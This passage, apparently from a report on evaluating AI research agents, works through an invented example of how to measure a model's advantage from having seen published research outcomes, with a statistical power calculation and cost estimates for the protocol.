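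In an invented example, each question has 16 candidate ideas, one of which works, so a random ranking would put the working idea in position 8.5 on average.

| Average result | Published questions | Unpublished questions |
|---|---|---|
| New model: position of the working idea in its ranking | 2.5 | 6 |
| New model: trials to success | 4 | 9 |
| Older model: trials to success | 10 | 11 |

The new model needs five more trials on the unpublished questions. If it tests its ideas in order, its less accurate ranking accounts for 3.5 of these. The other 1.5 come from repeated attempts and detours, perhaps because it drops the working idea too early when it hasn't read that the idea works. The older model needs one more trial on the unpublished questions, so they are probably a little harder. The estimated saving from published outcomes is therefore

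(9 − 4) − (11 − 10) = 4 trials

On the unpublished questions, the new model also places the working idea an average of 2.5 positions higher than a random ranking does. That advantage should carry over to real research on similar questions.

A reliable estimate would need many questions. Suppose the number of trials has a standard deviation of 5 in every group, each set has 20 questions, and the four averages are independent. The standard error of the estimate is then √(4 × 5²/20), or about 2.2 trials, so an estimated saving of four trials would have a 95 percent confidence interval of about 0 to 8. An 80 percent chance of detecting a true saving of four trials would require about 50 questions in each set.

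With two models, that means 200 runs. If each run used the full $3,000 that Kirgis and colleagues allowed, the models alone would cost $600,000. Chen and colleagues put the cost of one of their agents at about $4 an hour, so 200 runs of 48 hours would cost about $38,000, plus the cost of graphics processors. The protocol is much cheaper for short experiments with automatic scoring than for whole research papers.
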